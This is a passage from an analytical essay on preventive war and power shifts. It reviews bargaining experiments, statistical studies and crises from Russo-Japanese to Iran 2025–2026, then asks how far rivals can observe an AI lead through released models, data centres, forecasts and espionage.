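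Some slow growers will also have good reasons to keep quiet. Jelnov and colleagues' model includes governments that would rather risk an attack than open their facilities, and the unarmed small power in Baliga and Sjöström's model is safer if others can't see how weak it is. The existence of such states makes silence from others less suspicious. Silence is more suspicious when a state used to publish the relevant facts and then stops, because its rival knows it was once able and willing to provide them.

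## What do laboratory experiments and data on past wars show?

People who play bargaining games for money fight more often when power is about to shift against them, but much less consistently than the models predict. Studies of past wars also find that states are more likely to attack rivals whose power they could expect to grow. Researchers have tested the commitment problem more thoroughly than the effects of revealing a coming shift.

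### A rival who will be stronger for longer

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested whether people are more likely to fight when they expect to deal with a stronger rival for longer. The 72 student participants received $10 plus $1 for each point they earned. In each match, one student offered another a share of a prize worth 1 point per period. The second student could accept the share or fight for permanent control of the prize. Fighting cost each student 0.2 points. Both students knew that the one making the offers had a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first period and a 70% chance from the second period on.

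After each period, a computer decided at random whether the match would continue. The chance of continuing was 30% for half the students and 70% for the other half, so matches lasted an average of 1.4 and 3.3 periods respectively. At 30%, a declining player could expect 0.80 points from fighting at once and at most 1.07 from peace. At 70%, the player could expect 2.13 from fighting and at most 1.56 from peace. The model therefore predicts that declining players will always fight when the chance is 70%, and that when it is 30% they will accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

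Each student faced 11 opponents and then played a second series against the same people. The table shows how often declining players fought in the first period.

| | Short matches | Long matches |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, if the first offer is at least 0.73 | 0% | 100% |
| First series, all offers | 55% | 54% |
| First series, offers of 0.7 or more | 24% | 43% |
| Second series, all offers | 51% | 63% |
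| Second series, offers of 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, the difference in the second series is only weakly significant (p = 0.08, one-sided test). But many offers in the short matches were too low, averaging 0.63 even in the second series, and the model predicts that players will reject those. A fairer test includes only generous offers. Among these, the gap is 26 percentage points and very unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, more than a third of players fought when they should have accepted, and about two-fifths accepted when they should have fought.

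Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that a fight took away a smaller share of the prize in long matches. The loss was 0.2 points in both kinds of match, which was 14% of the average total prize in a short match but only 6% in a long one. Tingley acknowledges this difference, which follows from the model and would be hard to remove.

The students' behavior moved closer to the prediction with practice. Tingley also ran the long version in a game theory class, where some students played before a lecture on repeated games and others played after it. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to fight, though the margin of error includes zero. It is hard to know which series better represents a government. A government may face a major power shift only once in a generation, like a student in the first series, but it has advisers and far more time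 to think.

### What makes a declining player hold back?

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) varied more of the conditions, using 470 students in Nanjing who typically earned about $10 in an hour. Their game has two stages, each with a prize of 10 tokens. In each stage, the rising player offers a split and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each side 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20, including any the players had already agreed to divide.

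In the basic version, the declining player's chance of winning falls from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second. Fighting in the first stage earns that player 16 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The declining player can expect at most 10 from peace, because the rising player can hand over the whole first prize but has no reason to give up any of the second. The model therefore predicts war. Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature at a time.

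| Version of the game | Value of fighting at once | Prediction | Declining player fought in the first stage | Fought after an offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | War | 57% | 47% |
| Declining player starts with a 70% chance | 9 | Peace | 41% | 25% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | War | 72% | 65% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | Peace | 27% | 8% |
| Players exchange messages first | 11 | War | 29% | 23% |
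| Same opponent for all 20 rounds | 11 | War | 37% | 33% |

The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect of each change in strength or cost, but it wrongly predicts a fight in either every match or none. Small stakes may explain some of this error. In the basic version, fighting is worth only one token (about three US cents) more than the best offer, so a cautious player might well prefer a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11. When Abbink and colleagues made fighting much cheaper or much more expensive, the results moved closer to the prediction, and in the expensive version fights had almost disappeared by the later rounds.

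Abbink and colleagues describe the second row of the table as a test of a smaller power shift. The shift is smaller only because the declining player starts out weaker. That player's chance of winning in the second stage is 30% in both versions, and under these rules the prediction would be the same for any later chance below one half. So the comparison shows that people weigh fighting now against the best offer a rival can make, but not how they would react to news that the rival will become stronger than they had thought.

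The experiment gives more direct evidence about promises. Rising players announced in the first stage what they planned to offer in the second, and these announcements had no detectable effect on whether declining players fought. The declining players were right to ignore them, because when a match in the basic version reached the second stage, the rising player offered less than half a token out of 10 on average.

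In another version, the computer forced rising players to carry out their plans. Fighting fell from 57% to 44%, although the model predicts no fighting. One reason is that in 42% of matches the rising player promised less than 11 tokens in total, which was less than fighting was worth to the declining player. Declining players fought 32% of the time when the total was 11 or more, compared with 60% when it was lower. Binding promises did not raise rising players' earnings, because those who avoided a fight often paid more than they needed to. Declining players' average earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens.

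Letting the players talk reduced fighting more than enforcing their promises did, though talk plays no role in the model. Many pairs seem to have used their messages to agree on an equal split of the 20 tokens. Some gave the declining player all of the first prize and none of the second, and others divided each prize in half. The second arrangement requires trust, because the declining player gives up a good chance of winning a fight in return for 5 tokens now and the hope of 5 later. Declining players fought after 66% of first offers of 5 tokens in the basic version, but after only 31% when the players could talk.

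This is encouraging because rival governments normally talk to each other, which players in a silent game cannot do. But the students were dividing a prize with an obvious fair split, and a broken promise about the second stage could cost a player at most 10 tokens, or about 30 US cents. Governments often disagree about what a fair division would be, and a state that trusts the wrong rival can lose much more.

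### Varying information and commitment separately

In both of these experiments, every player was told the odds in advance, so neither can compare an information problem with a commitment problem. Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) makes that comparison, using laboratory games that separate the effect of private information, which one player has and the other lacks, from the effect of a commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but adding private information when power was about to shift made no significant difference.

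This is roughly what the bargaining models imply for a large power shift, because uncertainty adds little to the risk of war when a declining player would fight even a rival it understood perfectly. The result gives us reason not to expect openness alone to keep the peace while one side is rapidly gaining strength. It is weaker evidence that information doesn't matter, because an experiment can miss a real effect, especially if private information makes some players more aggressive and others more cautious.

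A public forecast also differs from private information because both sides may learn something new from it. An experiment could test the effect of forecasts with the uncertain two-period game described earlier, telling some pairs the rising state's later strength before they decide whether to fight and telling others only the odds. The model predicts that the forecast will raise the rate of war when a strong rival is unlikely and lower it when one is likely. Judging by the other experiments, real players would probably show a much smaller difference in each case, but the important test would be whether the effect changed direction between the two cases.

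Because the stakes were small, the fighting rates in these experiments are poor estimates of what governments would do. The experiments are still reasonable tests of the models, whose predictions depend only on the relative sizes of the payoffs. A 57% chance of war in a student laboratory is no guide to the chance of war between two nuclear powers, and the drop in fighting when its cost rose suggests that governments would be more careful. Tingley and Abbink and colleagues also described the game in neutral terms, so their players had no national loyalties, voters or generals to consider. Perhaps most importantly for disclosure, the students received exact odds from someone with no reason to lie to them, whereas a government has to estimate its own odds, often from what its rival chooses to show.

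### Measuring what leaders expected

Historians rarely know how likely a past leader thought victory was, let alone how likely the leader expected it to be ten years later. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) therefore built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that a state becomes more likely to start a war against another state as the other's expected future chance of winning a war rises.

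The finding fits the direction that the theory of preventive war predicts, and it identifies the attacker. This matters because a general link between power shifts and war could also arise if growing states start wars. The main weakness is that the forecasts come from Bell and Johnson's statistical model, not from the leaders themselves. A government might have feared a rival that the model rated as harmless, or overlooked one rated as dangerous. If such errors were random, they would probably make the effect look smaller than it was. If leaders systematically exaggerated the growth of states they already disliked, the bias could go either way.

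An online course text, *Commitment Problems*, uses a simpler measure, the actual change in two countries' relative power over the following year, based on an index of military and economic resources. The data cover 1816 to 2010 and include only pairs of neighbors and pairs with a major power. Pairs with a larger change ahead were more likely to begin a militarized dispute, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as wars. The link is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

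That result is only weak evidence against the theory. In half of all cases, the ratio between the two countries' resources changed by no more than about 5% in a year, and few models would predict a war over a change that small. A one-year window also misses a slow shift that leaders expect to continue for a decade. A dispute can itself change the balance of power over the following year, as the two countries arm for it or suffer damage from it, so even the small link that remains may partly reflect the effect of disputes on power.

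Two other studies are closer to the question of disclosure because they test whether uncertainty about a coming shift makes it less dangerous. Bas and Schub tested the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty* against data on power shifts and interstate wars, and found support for their view that war is less common than it would be if states could foresee how power will change. Dong (2024), in *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty*, estimated how uncertain states would have been at the time about each expected shift. Large expected shifts made war more likely, but less so as uncertainty about them grew.

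Dong's result is the closest the historical data come to testing whether a clearer forecast is more dangerous. However, it compares shifts that were easy to predict with others that were hard to predict, rather than following the same government before and after it learns something. Rivals whose shifts are easy to predict may also differ in other ways. For example, a long-running territorial dispute might lead a state to keep especially good records on its neighbor, making the neighbor's shifts easier to predict, and the same dispute could also cause a war.

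Documents can bring researchers closer to what officials believed. Schub (2016), in *Certainty and War*, measured how certain American officials sounded in declassified security documents from Cold War crises. State Department officials expressed less certainty than other officials. Greater certainty was associated with peace when State Department officials were heavily involved and with war when presidents sidelined them. This pattern supports Schub's view that unjustified confidence is dangerous, but the evidence covers only one government, and presidents may have sidelined their diplomats because they already leaned toward using force.

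Researchers have also tested the information problem with historical data on secret alliances, a form of hidden strength that historians can often uncover later. Bas and Schub (2016) found that conflict was more likely when a state had more numerous or more powerful secret allies than its opponents expected. Revealing such alliances might therefore have prevented some conflicts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a state that expects a war has more reason to seek secret allies. The findings also concern strength that a state already has, so they support disclosing current power more than disclosing where power is heading.

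Most records show that a conflict began but not which problem caused it. *Uncertainty and International Conflict* treats the start of a conflict as the product of two unseen processes, one for information problems and one for commitment problems, and estimates both together. This is sensible when the data mix the two causes, but the same events might contribute to both problems, and the estimates depend on the researchers' assumptions about how to tell the processes apart.

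### Wars that deterrence prevented

A threat that stops a rival from arming leaves neither a power shift nor a war for a statistician to count. This is a problem for any study of shifts that states choose to bring about, and the numbers from Debs and Monteiro's model show how badly it can mislead. In the earlier example with a 50% chance of detection, 70 plays of the game would on average produce these results:

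| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Target's new arms took effect | 0 | 8 |
| No new arms took effect | 50 | 12 |

Every war in this table happened because the deterrer knew or feared that a shift was coming. A preventive war that succeeds also stops the shift that provoked it. As a result, a researcher who compared completed shifts with wars would find no wars in the 8 cases with a shift and 50 wars in the 62 cases without one, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that power shifts prevent war.

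With a detection rate of 80% or more, the target never arms and the deterrer never attacks, so neither event would appear in the record. A researcher could not tell this case of successful deterrence from one in which two states had never thought of fighting. The same is true of the rising states Chadefaux describes, which quietly limit their own growth to avoid alarming a neighbor.

Bell and Johnson's method avoids part of this problem because it can forecast a shift that never happens. But such forecasts are better suited to gradual growth than to a secret decision to build a new weapon, and Debs and Monteiro think these decisions account for most large and rapid shifts. A laboratory experiment could record every threat that worked, since the researcher sees each choice. But in the experiments by Tingley and by Abbink and colleagues, the rising players grew stronger automatically, so nobody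 could deter them from doing so. For real governments, the best evidence of successful deterrence would be archival records of leaders who considered a weapons program and gave it up because they feared an attack.

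## What happened in past crises when a rival's growing strength came to light?

Archives and official inquiries show what some governments believed about a rival's growing strength, what they later learned, and why they attacked or held back. In the six crises described here, what governments expected to lose by attacking affected their decisions at least as much as the quality of their intelligence.

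### Japan and Russia, 1903–1904

In 1900, Russian troops occupied Manchuria, the Chinese region bordering Korea. Russia agreed in April 1902 to withdraw them in three stages, but missed the second deadline a year later. It was also finishing the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let it move soldiers from Europe much faster. Japan wanted control of Korea, and its army leaders argued in 1903 that it should settle the question of who controlled Korea soon, because Japan's military advantage in the region would not last.

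Japan could not stop Russia from finishing the Trans-Siberian Railway. It could negotiate a settlement or fight while the line was still a single track with a gap at Lake Baikal. It tried negotiating first, but Russia replied slowly and kept sending reinforcements. On February 6, 1904, Japan broke off relations, and two days later it attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur.

Streich and Levy (2016), in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*, use both problems to explain the outbreak of the war. The information problem helps explain why Russia conceded so little, since its leaders badly underrated Japan and didn't think peace required large concessions. The commitment problem helps explain why Japan didn't wait. Russia could break any promise it made about Korea once its reinforcements arrived, and it had already broken its promise to leave Manchuria.

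The effect of better information would therefore have depended on who received it. Russia might have offered more if it had known Japan's strength, but the more the Japanese learned about Russian reinforcements, the worse waiting looked.

Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Russo-Japanese War*, call the war a failure of rational bargaining theory, because many conditions favored a deal and an obvious one was available. Russia could have kept its position in Manchuria and left Korea to Japan. This objection is weaker if Japan had good reason to doubt that Russia would stay out of Korea. But governments can also miss a deal for reasons other than information and commitment problems. The Russian government, for example, was divided over how much to concede, and Japan could not be sure who spoke for the tsar.

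### Britain and Germany, 1938–1939

After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, British officials did not know how much more Hitler wanted. Alexander Cadogan, the most senior official in the Foreign Office, thought the annexation might be the first step in an expansion to the east but warned against jumping to that conclusion. At Munich in September, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. The country's main fortifications were there, so a concession meant to satisfy Hitler also made Germany stronger.

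On March 15, 1939, German troops occupied Prague. Hitler could no longer claim that he only wanted to unite German speakers, and two weeks later Britain promised to defend Poland's independence. Powell quotes a letter that Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, sent to Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain a few days before the war. If Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, Halifax wrote, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Germany invaded Poland on September 1, and Britain declared war two days later.

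In this account, evidence about Hitler's aims changed British policy. The evidence was convincing because it came from an action that broke the Munich agreement. By then, Britain could no longer stop Germany from becoming a great military power and could only decide where to resist it.

On another reading, Germany was the side that lacked information. Hitler had seen Britain give way over Czechoslovakia and may have doubted that it would fight for Poland. If so, a more believable British warning might have prevented or at least delayed the war. Powell accepts that this reading can fit the events of 1939, but finds it much harder to attribute Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 to doubt about British resolve.

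Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders made concessions to buy time to rearm, rather than mainly because they misjudged Hitler. If they are right, learning more about Hitler in 1938 would have changed policy less than Powell's account suggests, because Britain would still have wanted to delay a war until its air defenses were better.

It is also unclear which state was declining. In November 1937, Hitler told his senior commanders that Germany's relative strength would fall after 1943–1945 as other countries rearmed. Germany therefore had a motive to fight early, while Britain had some reason to wait. The case supports Powell's argument that learning about a rival can lead to war, but it is a poor example of a declining state that attacks as soon as it sees its rival growing.

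### The Soviet bomb, 1945–1954

American leaders knew after the Second World War that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, but they misjudged when it would succeed. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviets would most likely succeed in mid-1953 and could not succeed before mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion a few days later, and President Truman announced the discovery on September 23.

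The United States could not have stopped the Soviet atomic bomb program with a small attack, because it knew too little about where the main facilities were. It had no satellites, and its U-2 spy planes did not fly over the Soviet Union until 1956. The realistic alternative was a general war. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity but not, by itself, to force the government to surrender. Soviet troops could still advance quickly into Western Europe.

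The Soviet test ended the American monopoly, but the United States could still have tried to prevent the Soviet Union from building a large arsenal, and some officials wanted it to. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a public speech starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. A few weeks later, the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if he received the order.

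Truman instead ordered work on a hydrogen bomb and later approved a large military buildup. In April 1950, NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy, considered and rejected a surprise attack. It argued that an attack was unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender and that many Americans would find it morally repugnant. By the end of 1954, President Eisenhower's government had also ruled out preventive war as a policy.

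The moral objection is hard to separate from the military one, because no president had the option of an easy and effective attack. A more accurate forecast would have given Truman less time to prepare, but it would not have given him that option. Knowing exactly where the facilities were might have mattered more, since a strike on a few sites would have been more tempting than an attack on 70 cities. Even then, the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe.

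### China's first test, 1963–1964

The United States knew much more about China's nuclear program. American officials had satellite and U-2 photographs, and they considered an attack well before the first Chinese test. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) traces the debate through declassified records.

President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be very dangerous. In July 1963, he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, so the United States would have had to attack alone and risk bringing the two Communist powers back together.

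After Kennedy's death, officials looked more closely at what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, an analyst on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, argued in 1964 that it would change little for many years, because American nuclear forces were so much stronger. He thought attacking China's nuclear facilities would do serious political harm, carry large military risks, and probably only delay the program. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important ones.

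In late August 1964, new photographs convinced intelligence analysts that a site at Lop Nur, in western China, was meant for nuclear tests and could be ready in about two months. They still thought China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, because they did not expect it to have enough nuclear material. They had focused on plutonium, but China had produced enough enriched uranium to use instead.

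On September 15, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test its bomb than attack without provocation at that time. They left open the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador gave them no encouragement. On September 29, Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly announced that a Chinese test might come soon, to soften its political effect. China exploded its first bomb on October 16. Two days later, Johnson offered American support to countries without nuclear weapons if they faced nuclear blackmail.

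The American government had weeks of warning, and its announcement did not start a war. Better intelligence about the uranium would have corrected officials' estimate of the date, but the argument against attacking did not depend on the date. In terms of Debs and Monteiro's model, officials thought the power shift would do less harm than the war needed to stop it.

That judgment might have been different under another president. Kennedy seems to have worried more about a Chinese bomb than Johnson's advisers did, and Johnson faced an election in November 1964. If American leaders had expected China to become far more aggressive once it had the bomb, they could have used the same photographs to choose targets.

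### Iraq, 2002–2003

In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and would probably have a weapon within the decade if not stopped. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and saw no compelling evidence of a full program. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States invaded on March 20.

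American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991. Debs and Monteiro argue that fear of this program was the main reason for the invasion, which would make it a mistaken preventive war. They acknowledge that people still debate whether the weapons were the real motive or a useful political argument.

They think the attacks of September 11, 2001, explain much of the timing of the Iraq War. The attacks made American officials less confident that intelligence agencies would give them enough warning, and more afraid that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. Officials also expected a fairly easy war, because the United States had beaten Iraq with little difficulty in 1991.

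Unlike Iraq, North Korea had a nuclear weapons program, but it could also do enormous damage to American allies with conventional weapons. The United States already had few military options against it, so a North Korean bomb would change less than an Iraqi one. The United States therefore attacked Iraq and not North Korea.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a government can attack a rival preventively without being sure that the rival is arming. The more harmful the new weapons would be compared with a war, the less certain the government needs to be. If it considered a nuclear Iraq 100 times as harmful as a war, it would need to see only a 1% chance that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro compare this reasoning to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which treated unlikely catastrophes as though they were certain.

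In a reply on Duck of Minerva, David Lake questioned whether uncertainty had much to do with the Iraq War. He argued that everyone in the Bush administration, and nearly everyone outside it, was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. In his view, leaders acted as if they had full information, but the information was wrong. He added that the Clinton administration had not shared this belief, and that bargaining theory does not explain where the belief came from.

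Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not certain Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. The State Department bureau's dissent shows that some people in the government were not convinced, at least about nuclear weapons. But it gives little evidence of how sure the president and his closest advisers were, and their beliefs mattered most.

The disagreement affects what inspections could have achieved. A leader who is certain that a rival is hiding weapons may treat a clean inspection as proof that the rival hides them well. A leader as extremely cautious as the one Debs and Monteiro describe would become less suspicious but might still attack. If this leader starts with a 30% suspicion, and inspectors who would find an existing program 90% of the time find nothing, the suspicion falls to about 4%, still well above a 1% threshold for attacking. Either account can therefore explain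 why ElBaradei's report did not stop the invasion.

Lake had argued that Saddam Hussein failed to prove his innocence because he wanted to deter Iran and enemies at home. Debs and Monteiro replied that he had been trying to deter them for more than a decade, so this cannot explain why war came in 2003. They also thought he had a risky but rational plan, hoping that France or Russia would block the invasion and, if that failed, intending to cause enough American casualties to turn the American public against the war. Their reply explains the timing of the war better than it explains why Saddam did not prove his innocence. Ambiguity about his weapons was much more dangerous for him after 2001 than in the 1990s, yet he did too little to end it.

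A further objection, published in Washington Monthly, is that Debs and Monteiro thought a limited strike on a few nuclear facilities in Iran would cost too much, yet their explanation of the Iraq War requires that an invasion and a long occupation did not seem too costly. They could reply that leaders act on the costs they expect, and that American leaders expected an easy war. But then their explanation depends heavily on an error about cost, which was one of Lake's main points.

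Coe offers a different rationalist explanation, in which the costs of arming made peace with Iraq more expensive than war. If this is correct, proof that Iraq had no weapons program in 2003 might not have prevented the war, because the United States would still have had to pay to contain Iraq in later years.

A government willing to wait could have learned more about Iraq's weapons. The inspectors wanted more time, and Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq War later found that the diplomatic options had not run out. But the United States already had an invasion force in the region, and its commanders wanted to fight before the hot weather.

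### Iran, 2025–2026

By the spring of 2025, Iran was enriching uranium to 60% purity, a short technical step from the 90% normally used in weapons. Outsiders knew roughly how much of this uranium Iran had but disagreed about what it intended. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that American agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. On June 13, the day Israel began bombing Iran, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could produce one within a year, or perhaps within a few months.

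The day before Israel attacked, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing made this impossible, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel must have prepared such a large operation well before the declaration, so the declaration probably did not cause the attack. But the timing shows that a state may start to disclose more when its rival has already decided to strike.

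The United States joined the attack on June 22. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the 12-day war destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said in October that there was no evidence Iran had repaired the nuclear facilities damaged in either year, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

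The attacks also left outsiders knowing much less. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA's estimate that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% dates from June 13, 2025. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to 10 bombs if Iran decided to make them. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to for 17 months. They did not know exactly where the newly declared Isfahan plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material.

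Iran has refused to discuss renewed monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Iran's complaint about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and its demand that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. The four Western powers that pressed Iran in November answered that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran may be using its concerns as an excuse to hide something, but a state that has been bombed twice also has an obvious reason not to reveal where its remaining material is.

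Debs and Monteiro predicted in 2013 that Iran's nuclear program would survive a limited strike. The lack of repairs at known sites counts against that prediction, but because uranium is missing, nobody can rule out work at other sites. Iran now has less equipment, but governments watching it have much less evidence about what remains.

Israel also had a better opportunity to attack in 2025 than in earlier years. During 2024, it had weakened Iran's air defenses and Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, which made an attack less risky. That opportunity could explain the attack even if news of the growing stockpile had not made Israel more afraid of the program.

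### What better information would have changed

Sorting the cases requires guessing what each government would have done with facts it did not have. The table gives the most plausible guess for each case.

| Crisis | Information that mattered most | Likely effect of better information |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Whether a nuclear program existed and whether the United States could detect a future one | Could have prevented war |
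| Russia and Japan, 1904 | Japan's military strength | Might have prevented war |
| Russia and Japan, 1904 | Russia's growing forces | Hastened war |
| Britain and Germany, 1939 | Hitler's aims | Hastened Britain's decision to fight |
| Iran, 2025 | The size and location of the nuclear program | Probably made an attack easier |
| Soviet Union, 1949 | The date of the first bomb | Little difference, because war was too costly |
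| China, 1964 | The date of the first test | Little difference, because an attack was too costly |

The Iraq War is the best candidate for a war that information could have prevented, but a single inspection that found nothing would not have been enough. American leaders would have needed strong proof that Iraq had no weapons program, confidence that monitoring would catch a new one, and a willingness to change their minds. If Lake is right about how convinced they were, that willingness was the hardest of the three to get.

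Iran is the hardest case to classify. Evidence that it had not decided to build a bomb was already available but did not protect it, because Israel feared what Iran could do with its uranium. More openness about the stockpile would not have removed that fear, and more openness about its location would have helped an attacker. An agreement to ship the uranium abroad or dilute it might have done more, because it would have limited what Iran could do.

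The Soviet and Chinese cases show that a government can watch a dangerous rival become stronger and still decide not to fight. They do not show that disclosure is always safe when war would be very destructive. American restraint depended on leaders believing that the harm from an attack would outweigh the benefits, and both programs would have been in greater danger if a small strike had looked likely to succeed.

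## What kind of power shift is an AI lead, and how much of it can a rival see?

An AI lead grows mainly because companies want to sell better products, and a foreign government would struggle to stop them by threatening war. But a few companies and governments decide how fast the technology advances and who gets the best chips. A rival can follow the pace of progress fairly well, while the methods behind it and the technology's military uses are much easier to hide.

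Both features matter because, in Debs and Monteiro's model, better detection helps keep the peace only when a threat could stop the shift.

### Could a threat stop AI progress?

One argument that AI progress is exogenous is that many companies drive it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Each risks losing customers to the others if it slows down, so a rival government would have to deter a whole industry. AI progress would then resemble economic growth, but it may be too fast for Powell's reassurance about slow growth to apply.

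AI also does part of the research that produces better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that progress at the American developer Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup. When AI helps improve AI, fewer new decisions are needed to keep progress going.

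But companies choose when to train a new model, and they can wait. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Governments can also choose to speed up development. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A government able to run such a program could presumably also order its companies to slow down.

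Choices affect the gap between two countries even more than they affect progress, because a government can also widen the gap by holding its rival back. Ahmed lists American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, among the pressures on Chinese developers. Even if no threat could stop American companies from improving their models, a threat or a bargain might change American policy on chips.

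Commercial profit makes deterrence harder in Debs and Monteiro's model. In the earlier example, arming cost the target 0.1 and gained it 0.5, and the deterrer had to detect 80% of programs to prevent it. Suppose the same investment also earns 0.2 from customers. If the target keeps this income even after an attack, no rate of detection will deter it, because the income alone exceeds the cost of arming. If an attack would also eliminate the income, the deterrer has to detect about 86% of programs.

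A threat can therefore deter a profitable industry if an attack would destroy the profits and the government can make its companies stop. A strike on one data center might meet neither condition, since a large company could move the work elsewhere. A general war would do far more damage, but a threat to start one over a commercial product is hard to believe. For now, AI progress is close to exogenous from a foreign rival's point of view, although the leading country's own government could slow it.

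That would change if a government took over the leading project. One decision-maker could then start or stop the work, and it would be harder to deny a military purpose. The project might also give up commercial income, which would make the project easier to deter. But it would probably stop releasing products, so its rival would lose some of its best evidence. A takeover would move AI toward the situation in which Debs and Monteiro expect wars, where a threat could work but the deterrer lacks the information it needs.

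### What a rival can see

A released model is the most reliable evidence, because a foreign analyst can test it without trusting its maker. The leading country can do at least what that model can. Developers of open-weight models also let anyone download the model. In *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) counts openness among the strengths of China's models. American analysts can run these models on their own computers, while Chinese analysts can only send questions to most of the leading American ones. The lagging state may therefore be easier to measure than the leading one.

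Computing sites are also hard to hide. A large data center needs land, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, and satellites can photograph it. Its power supply limits how much computing it can do. Publicly traded companies must also report what they spend. A rival can learn much more from this than the United States knew about Soviet nuclear sites in 1949. But it can't tell from photographs and accounts whether a data center is being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or do military work.

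Data centers are a poor guide to how good the resulting models are. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing went into training Anthropic's models. A rival that counted data centers would have misjudged both how the company was advancing and what it could do with the same equipment.

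Espionage can fill some of these gaps. Unlike a spy who photographs a missile, a spy who copies an AI model's files also acquires the model itself. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived. If those analysts are right, a theft could both reveal a lead and shrink it.

Any foreign government can read published forecasts. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AIs for research than employ the best human researchers without AI. Even the most bullish of them had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR published its estimate for Anthropic, all of them said it would likely happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

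### What stays hidden

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR still published its conclusions, which revealed how fast the company was working while protecting its methods. In the bargaining models, a declining state most needs to know that speed. Even METR's staff, who saw the evidence, were very unsure how to interpret it.

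Developers have stronger models internally than the ones they sell, and a rival has to guess how much stronger. Companies sometimes choose to give a clue, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when it published a graph of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph includes an internal model well ahead of anything the company had released.

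Military use is the hardest to observe. An army can secretly run a commercial model on its own computers to plan operations or look for weaknesses in enemy networks. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without realizing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

### Civilian and military AI in the "dead zone"

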